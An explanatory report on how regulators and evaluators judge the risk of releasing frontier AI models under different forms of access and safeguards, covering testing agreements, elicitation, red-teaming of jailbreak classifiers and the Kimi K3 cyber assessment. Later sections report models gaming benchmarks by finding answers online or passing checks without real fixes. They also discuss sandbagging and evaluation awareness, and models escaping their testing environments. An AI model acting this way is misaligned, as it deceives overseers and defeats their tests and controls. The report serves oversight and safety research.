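# How regulators assess the risk of releasing an AI model when its capabilities depend on access and safeguards

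## What a regulator has to judge before a model is released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model that helps a biologist with a laboratory protocol or a programmer with a bug may also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so developers, and increasingly governments, assess these models before release. Release here means making a model available to anyone outside its developer, from a few vetted partners to the whole public. Assessors test the model for dangerous abilities, mainly in chemistry, biology and cyber-attack, and try to break the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The law now covers parts of this process in the European Union and California, while in the United Kingdom the process depends on agreement with the developers.

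Tests measure what a model can do, but a regulator has to judge the risk of making it available to certain people with certain safeguards in place. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They also depend on what attackers want and can afford, the products that companies build the model into, and society's other defences. Even a very capable model helps with only some of the steps towards an attack. The attacker still needs equipment, materials and a means of delivery, and existing controls on those may matter more than anything the developer does.

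### Capability, safeguards and risk

A model's underlying capability is what it can do when testers draw out its best performance with safeguards off. Its available capability is what a particular user can get from it with a given form of access and set of safeguards. If a model can write working attack code but refuses every such request from the public, its underlying capability is high, but ordinary users have almost none of that capability available to them while the refusals hold.

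Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model tools or more computing time, or train it further on similar tasks. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Developers who sign up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, therefore commit to being at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers they have in mind. If evaluators had less time or money than a real attacker would, NIST recommends that they account for the difference when they interpret their results.

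A safeguard, which many sources call a "mitigation", is any measure that prevents, limits or detects harmful use of a released model. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. They especially look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful tasks.

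Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A poorly guarded model has a high residual risk, but its marginal risk may be small if an equally capable model is already free to download.

Turning an estimate of risk into a decision requires a risk acceptance criterion, a rule written beforehand for deciding whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model. Older industries use numerical criteria. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum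 and colleagues, 2026) compares these figures with the practice of AI developers, who mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards at each successive threshold. In both cases, the thresholds describe the model rather than the conditions of its release. As Ziosi and colleagues argue, they capture the possibility of harm but tend to leave out the circumstances that make harm likely.

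### The forms of access

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) split access into three parts: which component of the model a developer shares, what the user may do with it, and who the user is. In practice, a few combinations cover most cases, and the table lists them from the narrowest access to the widest.

| Form of access | Who can reach the model | Safeguards that survive | What weakens or disappears |
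|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Staff permissions, logging, security controls | Refusals and classifiers, where staff use unguarded versions |
| Vetted partners | Named people and organisations | Identity checks, contracts, logging, power to revoke access | Refusals and classifiers, where the developer relaxes them |
| Public interface | Anyone who can open an account | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, bans, rapid fixes | Knowledge of who the user is |
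| Fine-tuning access | Customers who train the model further on the developer's servers | Classifiers, monitoring, bans | Refusal training |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download and run the model, or find a host for it | Gaps in dangerous knowledge; refusal training until someone removes it | Classifiers, monitoring, bans, power to withdraw the model |

Developers often run their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside the company sees them, and outsiders know least about this stage. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some researchers suspect that formal rules for such internal use are largely absent. NIST suggests logging what employees ask, limiting access to a subset of them, and, for the most dangerous models, requiring several people to be present.

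Under trusted access, a developer releases a model, or its riskier functions, only to users who have passed a check, so protection depends on choosing users rather than blocking requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes this for all of the most capable systems, with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. These measures do not stop a harmful answer from reaching a vetted user who turns out to be dishonest, but they make such a user easier to find afterwards and may deter some others.

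A public interface is a chat window or an API, which lets other software call the model. The model stays on the developer's servers, and all the technical safeguards can work at once. Fine-tuning access can remove one of these safeguards. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that further training can override a model's guardrails even when its weights stay private and the customer means no harm. The developer can still monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

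An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Safeguards that run on the developer's servers don't protect downloaded copies, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user can remove it with further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may have a longer-lasting effect. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering can produce models that robustly lack knowledge of complex scientific subjects, though it works poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

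Kembery and colleagues warn against reading the "spectrum of access" as a scale of danger on which each step adds a fixed amount, and the same caution applies to the table. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that the risk of malicious use rises with access, while the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates. Its evidence comes from a working group, a survey and interviews, so these conclusions rest on expert opinion rather than direct measurement.

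How many people can use a released model also depends on its hardware requirements and its interface. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that in early 2025, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, not counting servers. Small versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. An easy interface brings in people who could not set up a model themselves. A regulator therefore cannot infer the number of malicious users from the form of release alone.

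### A worked example

The example below is invented, and none of its numbers describes a real model. A developer has a model that could help with one kind of attack. Compared with the tools they already have, it raises a malicious user's chance of success by two percentage points. For one year of use, a simple estimate of the marginal risk is:

expected extra successful attacks = malicious users × share who get past safeguards × added chance of success

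| Release | Malicious users | Share who get past safeguards | Added chance of success | Expected extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Trusted access, no blocking | 5 | 100% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Open weights | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 20 |
| Public interface, weaker safeguards | 1,000 | 10% | 2% | 2 |

Every row describes the same model, with the same score on any test of underlying capability, but the open-weight release is 200 times as risky as trusted access. The ranking also depends on the bypass share. The public interface and trusted access are equally risky at a bypass share of 0.5%, but the public interface is twice as risky at 1% and 20 times as risky at 10%.

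If a regulator accepts, for example, only releases expected to cause fewer than one extra attack a year, trusted access passes and open weights fail by a wide margin. The public interface passes at first but fails once the bypass share reaches 10%. A regulator who wanted a single capability threshold for all these releases would have to set it for the worst case, at an added chance of 0.1%. That threshold would also forbid the well-guarded public interface, even though it comfortably meets the criterion.

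The risk also depends on how long a safeguard stays broken. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak on the first day, the bypass share may jump to 100%, making the public interface as dangerous as open weights. If the developer fixes the flaw after a month, the year's total falls to just under 2, assuming the attacks are spread evenly over the year.

The choice of baseline can change the result just as much. Suppose four open-weight models are released in a row, each adding half a percentage point to what the one before it allowed. Each accounts for 5 extra attacks when measured against its predecessor. All four pass under a looser criterion of fewer than 10 extra attacks, but together they add 20. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers measure marginal risk against a variety of baselines, including human performance, a company's own previous model and competitors' models, and that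 total risk can therefore climb without any single release appearing responsible.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out a fuller version of this calculation for a hypothetical developer. The authors include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers. In their version a safeguard costs the attacker time. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* the probability of success after time *t*. The risk is then

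*R* = *aD* ∫ *p(t) f(t) dt*

and the marginal risk is *R* with the guarded model minus *R* with no AI assistant at all. To find *p(t)* for the guarded model, the developer first estimates it for an unguarded one. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, then measures how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. If an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r* of them, the unguarded model takes *r/Q* days. The guarded one takes *r/Q* plus the evasion time *E(r)* to reach the same chance of success. Safeguards reduce risk to the extent that attackers run out of patience during the extra time.

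A safeguard that can sometimes be bypassed may still give substantial protection against a novice who will give up after three weeks. It gives little protection if a handful of requests is enough to do the harm, and Clymer and colleagues say that their approach is hard to justify in such cases. They also simulate the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who can respond within one month has time to act.

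### What testers can measure and what they must guess

Of the three inputs in the simple formula, testers can get at two, at least in part.

Testers can study how much a model raises novices' chance of success by giving them a task with and without the model and comparing the results. They can't run the experiment on the real dangerous task, so they substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one or test single steps of a longer process. NIST cautions that performance on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another, even when the two look related.

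Red teams can probe the share of malicious users who get past safeguards, but their findings before release are closer to a minimum than an estimate, because many more people start looking for ways through once the model is public. The 1% in the example was optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. Most malicious users are not that sophisticated, so 50% would be the wrong figure to put in the formula, but it shows how much the result depends on which attackers the developer assumes.

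The number of malicious users and the figure of five dishonest people among the vetted partners are both guesses. The second depends on how well the vetting works, which few have tried to measure. Clymer and colleagues use expert judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the time attackers will invest, the damage from each success and the chance of success without AI. They call their work a toy model "with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is still generally better than having no model.

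Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in a guess distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in a measurement, and more careful capability testing cannot correct the guess. Developers can partly compensate by following NIST's advice to compare a new model with similar ones already in use, whose real-world misuse they can observe, and to leave a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the level they will accept. The European Commission's chapter requires its signatories to leave such a margin, which must cover weak elicitation, later gains in capability and the failure of safeguards. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left the margin out.

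### Who does the judging

Four parties make these judgements, and they answer different questions.

The developer decides whether to release a model, and it has the most information and the most to gain from releasing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Amazon policy under which the testing team tells senior leadership about any model that exceeds a critical threshold. The same leaders approve the safeguards and review the tests of them as part of a "go/no-go decision". The paper gave Amazon a score of only 10% for having designated people who can advise and challenge management on such decisions.

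An outside evaluator, whether a company, a non-profit or a government institute, reports what a model did under test but does not usually decide anything. How much access it has to the model limits what it can find. Outside evaluators are also not always independent. Ziosi and colleagues recount that in early audits the developer often chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication.

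A regulator judges whether the developer has met a legal standard, which may be quite different from judging whether the model is safe. Under the EU's Code, the developer writes its own acceptance criteria, applies them, and sends its justification to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office then decides whether the justification holds. On the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to back that judgement by demanding information, access to models and recalls.

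A court is involved last and decides the narrower question of whether a developer broke a duty or an agency exceeded its powers. Judges work from the record the other parties have left. If nobody wrote down the standard beforehand, the court has little to judge the decision by.

### From ad hoc decisions to written reasons

In 2024 developers had published very little about how they decided who could access their models. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described these decisions as "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties in its safety framework but gave no criteria for who counted as one. Meta's chief executive had said the company would not open-source a model if doing so seemed irresponsible, but the company had not explained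 how it would judge this. Only Anthropic, in a then-recent update to its framework, referred explicitly to access controls. The paper is short and based on a few companies' public documents, so it cannot show how carefully developers deliberated in private.

Kembery and Reed wanted each developer to adopt a "Responsible Access Policy". The developer would test a model's capabilities separately under each form of access, assess the risk from each group of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. A grid would then show, for each user group and form of access, how strong the evidence was that such access was safe. Kembery and Reed urged the most caution about making weights downloadable.

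The EU's Code has since turned part of that proposal into a commitment. Signatories to the European Commission's chapter treat the release strategy as a possible source of risk and choose safeguards to suit it. They report which versions they will offer and how safeguards and risks differ between them. They also have to explain how they reached the decision to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. This makes their release decisions less "opaque" than before, at least to the AI Office.

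The criticism "lacking in empirical substantiation" is less outdated. Ziosi and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that developers' frameworks still concentrate on what models can do and give less systematic attention to access and context. The Code gives "limiting API access to vetted users" as an example of a safeguard but leaves the vetting to the developer, a gap similar to the one Kembery and Reed found in OpenAI's framework two years earlier.

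## Government testing before release: what evaluators are given and what tests can show

The main US government evaluator of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests American developers' models by agreement, often before release, and Chinese models once they are available. How much it can learn depends heavily on which version of a model the developer provides, and on how much time and information CAISI is given.

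### The US testing agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

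The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and changed its brief. In the Department of Commerce announcement, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. He said CAISI would instead evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. According to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers expected the institute to shift from safety to acceleration, but it continued testing.

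On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That count appears to include tests done after release, so it doesn't show how many results arrived in time to affect a release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments.

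NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, drive "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed about AI capabilities. Its announcement does not mention a pass mark or any power to hold back a model. Under the agreements, CAISI can report any weakness it finds to the developer, who decides what to do about it.

### Why ability and safeguards need separate tests

If a model tested with its safeguards on gives no help with an attack, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards are blocking it. The difference matters because safeguards can fail after release. If the model has the ability, it may become dangerous the day someone finds a jailbreak.

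Testers measure a model's underlying capability with its safeguards off. The developer disables the classifiers and supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The result indicates how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. A separate test, with the safeguards on, measures how hard it is to access that capability. A developer can tolerate weak safeguards on a model with little dangerous ability, but if the model is highly capable, the case for releasing it depends almost entirely on the safeguard test.

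Publishing only the results from tests with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone later found a jailbreak, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### A capability test from threat to score

A joint British and American test of a Chinese model in July 2026 shows how evaluators express a threat as a number. Moonshot AI released the model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to make its weights downloadable by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

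Evaluators begin by describing a threat, meaning who might use the model and what harm they might do with it. CAISI's tests of American models have covered offensive hacking and help with building biological or nuclear weapons, according to CyberScoop. For Kimi K3, the evaluators looked only at cyberattacks. They considered a user who wants to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and one who has the model attack a company's network on its own.

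The evaluators then choose tasks to stand in for the threat. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to work through a series of stages, which starts with reaching the flawed code and crashing the program and ends with arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. For the network attack, the evaluators used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

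How far a model appears to trail the frontier can depend on the tasks used to test it. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier.

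Evaluators next decide how much elicitation to attempt, meaning how hard they try to draw out a model's capabilities. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The closed American models in the comparison were tested with their system-level safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the evaluators could run only some of their usual tests.

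Interpreting a model's test score requires a baseline. In biology and chemistry, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts, and it grades cyber tasks from novice to expert. The baselines for Kimi K3 were other models. Comparing it with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, comes close to measuring marginal risk because anyone could already download GLM-5.2. The comparison with the leading American models shows how far Kimi K3 trails the frontier but doesn't measure how much danger it adds.

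Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. All of Kimi K3's credit came from the lower stages. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times.

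To put models on one scale, the evaluators use a method inspired by item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. On their scale a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by

10^(*d*/400)

If a model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than the others' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

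The last step is to infer harm from scores. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They also noted that the simulation is easier than reality because it has no active defenders or defensive tools, doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was designed to include an attack path that works.

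One success in ten attempts is also thin evidence. If the attempts are independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even if the true rate is 10%, the risk depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who can retry unnoticed has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts, but if defenders lock the attacker out after the first failure, the chance is 10%. The simulation cannot show which case is more realistic because it has no defenders watching for intruders.

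Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested and what evidence connects the two. The evaluators' claim about small, weakly defended networks is close to what they tested, but a claim about a bank's network would need much more evidence. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more broadly that static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about how systems perform in the world.

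The Kimi K3 results also show why any ranking of models has to state which safeguards were active. The American models ranked higher with their system-level safeguards disabled, but their public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with an attack from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model. The evaluators did not test that comparison, though it is more relevant to what the public can do with each model.

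### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test follows the same steps. The threat is a type of attacker, for example a novice with a few weeks to spare, and the task is a set of requests that the safeguards should block. Effort means the skill, time and inside knowledge that the testers bring to the attack. The baseline is the same model without safeguards. Testers need this comparison because a jailbreak sometimes gets the model to answer but makes the answer worse, so the scoring should record how useful the answer is as well as whether the model gave one.

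CAISI and AISI have run such tests on Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", which detect and prevent jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest account. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic provided models at every level of protection, from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unguarded model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, the content rules and the classifiers' scores for each attempt.

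The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of them, but in one case it judged a patch insufficient and restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The testers also built automated systems that improve an attack step by step, and one of these turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

This is good evidence that government testers can improve a safeguard, but much weaker evidence of how strong the safeguard was by the end, because Anthropic's account gives no success rates or attack times. Clymer and colleagues' method of estimating risk depends on knowing how long safeguards delay an attacker. The results are also harder to apply to real attacks because the testers had inside knowledge that most criminals would lack.

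A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves much less. If testers try 300 independent attacks and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of attacks of that kind would succeed. That figure does not cover methods the testers never tried, and real attackers copy methods that work.

### How capability results go wrong

The best-known error is to underestimate a model through weak elicitation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software as part of what a test measures. A score therefore applies only to the model in the set-up tested. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was measured with a fixed token budget, and a user with more money or better tools might get further. Once the weights are public, a user could also train the model specifically for hacking.

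Charnock and colleagues explain that elicitation is hard for outsiders because an evaluator who can only send requests and read the answers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator uses. Letting evaluators train the model on their own data gives a more reliable upper estimate of its capabilities, as does giving them more time. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on basic prompting and existing benchmarks, and can't build new tests or repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

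Leaked answers and faulty scoring, by contrast, inflate test results. In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search for cheating in the records of its earlier tests, and people then checked the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the answer online in three instances and its predecessor o3 in one. In another case agents found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code with the fault already fixed. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic checks without properly fixing the problem.

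The failures on CVE-Bench are harder to interpret. In this test, a model has to exploit a specific vulnerability to produce an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed one server with endless random data, and the automatic scorer counted this as a success. The score was wrong as a measure of skill at exploiting that vulnerability, but the server did go down, and a real attacker might not care how. Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on the threat the evaluators meant to measure.

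Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none succeeded. CAISI warned that its search could have missed cases of cheating. These counts come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The only two models that CAISI caught finding Cybench answers online were among the newest and most capable it examined, so the problem may grow as models get better at using tools.

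A benchmark also becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. The leading American models already average 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", which leaves little room to tell a somewhat better model from a much better one. Scores may then level off because the test has become too easy, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that progress has slowed.

Errors are hardest to detect when a model behaves differently under test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, uses "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. A model that can also deceive could appear harmless in every test and act otherwise after release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception in testing. In capability tests, the similar concern is sandbagging,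 in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Repeating the same method may not expose sandbagging, because the model can underperform each time. Reading the model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or a poor effort from a real limit, and access to its internal activity may reveal more.

### What evaluators can see

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. With black-box access to the model, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it on the evaluator's data. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change its internal states and examine the classifiers directly. Access to a version without refusal training still counts as black-box if evaluators see only what it writes. CAISI may therefore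 still lack other kinds of access to the unguarded models it receives.

Information from the developer helps evaluators interpret test results. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, can show whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed not to do it. Details of the training data indicate which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. Evaluators can also check the developer's own test results for anything they missed, though they do not always receive those results in full. In one case, OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

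The paper combines the three parts into "access levels". Each level includes everything in the one above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training, written reasoning, and classifiers that can be switched off | Sensitive topics in the training data, system prompt, summary of internal results, description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
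| AL2 | Grey-box: further training on the evaluator's data, probabilities of each possible next word, classifier responses | Settings and tools used in deployment, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A more reliable upper estimate of ability, and how safeguards hold up under targeted attack |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of internal states, custom training methods, direct access to classifiers | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports, safeguard settings | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of ability, and whether the developer's own claims hold up |

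Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information, so evaluators may get more access under private arrangements. The access described publicly often falls short even of AL1. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Anthropic's work with CAISI and AISI included elements of AL2, such as classifier scores.

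One kind of access cannot always make up for another. An evaluator who can only send requests to a model may never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even with a full description of the training data. Extra documents help little if the evaluators have no time to read them. But if testing takes a long time, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluators examined.

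The authors suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. By that reasoning, a government that made release conditional on a test would need AL3, the deepest level of access, which no outside evaluator was known to have had.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have commercial reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size and structure. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warns that outside access can jeopardise trade secrets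 and the controls developers use to prevent misuse.

The security worry is stronger for the most dangerous models. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version for help with a cyber-attack, and a leaked list of classifier weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past the classifiers. The worst case is theft of the model's weights. Apollo Research takes the security concern seriously but replies that comparable industries, such as cybersecurity, have solved similar problems.

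Developers can provide much of the deeper access without handing over the weights. Evaluators can run their tests through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, staff screening and confidentiality agreements. They argue that AL2 is feasible today. The case for white-box access is less settled, since it relies on comparisons with other industries and on technology that still has practical limits. One such tool, the secure enclave, processes data without exposing it but requires all parties to be online at once. Such tools also need to become more efficient before they can handle the largest computations.

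Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer who saw them could train a model on the answers, deliberately or not, and spoil the test. A secure arrangement therefore has to hide the model's details from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer.

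Staff time is a more ordinary obstacle, because someone has to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards, which would reduce negotiation, and a dedicated contact person at the company. These measures would reduce the staff time each test takes, but a four-week evaluation can still delay a release. Competitive pressure gives developers a reason to keep evaluations short, and NIST's description of the US agreements includes no minimum length.

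### Who sees the results

Even a thorough test is of limited use to the public if the findings stay private. Thorsten Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of their testing environments and into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing this, but nobody outside could have discovered or verified it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts persist about the science and the evaluators' independence.

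CAISI had published some of its findings, including a report on GLM-5.2 that covered cyber abilities for which, CAISI noted, the developer had released no results. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities. In a letter quoted in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared three weeks later, so the pause was not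 absolute.

By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to the story, the office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of AISI, its British counterpart. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others think the connection could bring it more influence and money. AISI has published results on American models, including a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow cyber tasks, which Digital Watch summarised in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

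## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two releases and a US suspension order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both, and the company shut them down for everyone. This was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

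Anthropic had introduced an earlier model, Mythos, in April. It can find unknown software flaws and chain them into working attacks. The company considered it too dangerous for the public and gave it to 12 launch partners, and later to about 40 more US software companies, so that they could find and fix their own flaws before attackers did. Mythos 5 continued this programme, called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on launch day that guardrails in Fable 5 pass certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two releases therefore had the same underlying capability, but the public was meant to have access to much less of it.

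Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that no model could yet resist every jailbreak.

### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

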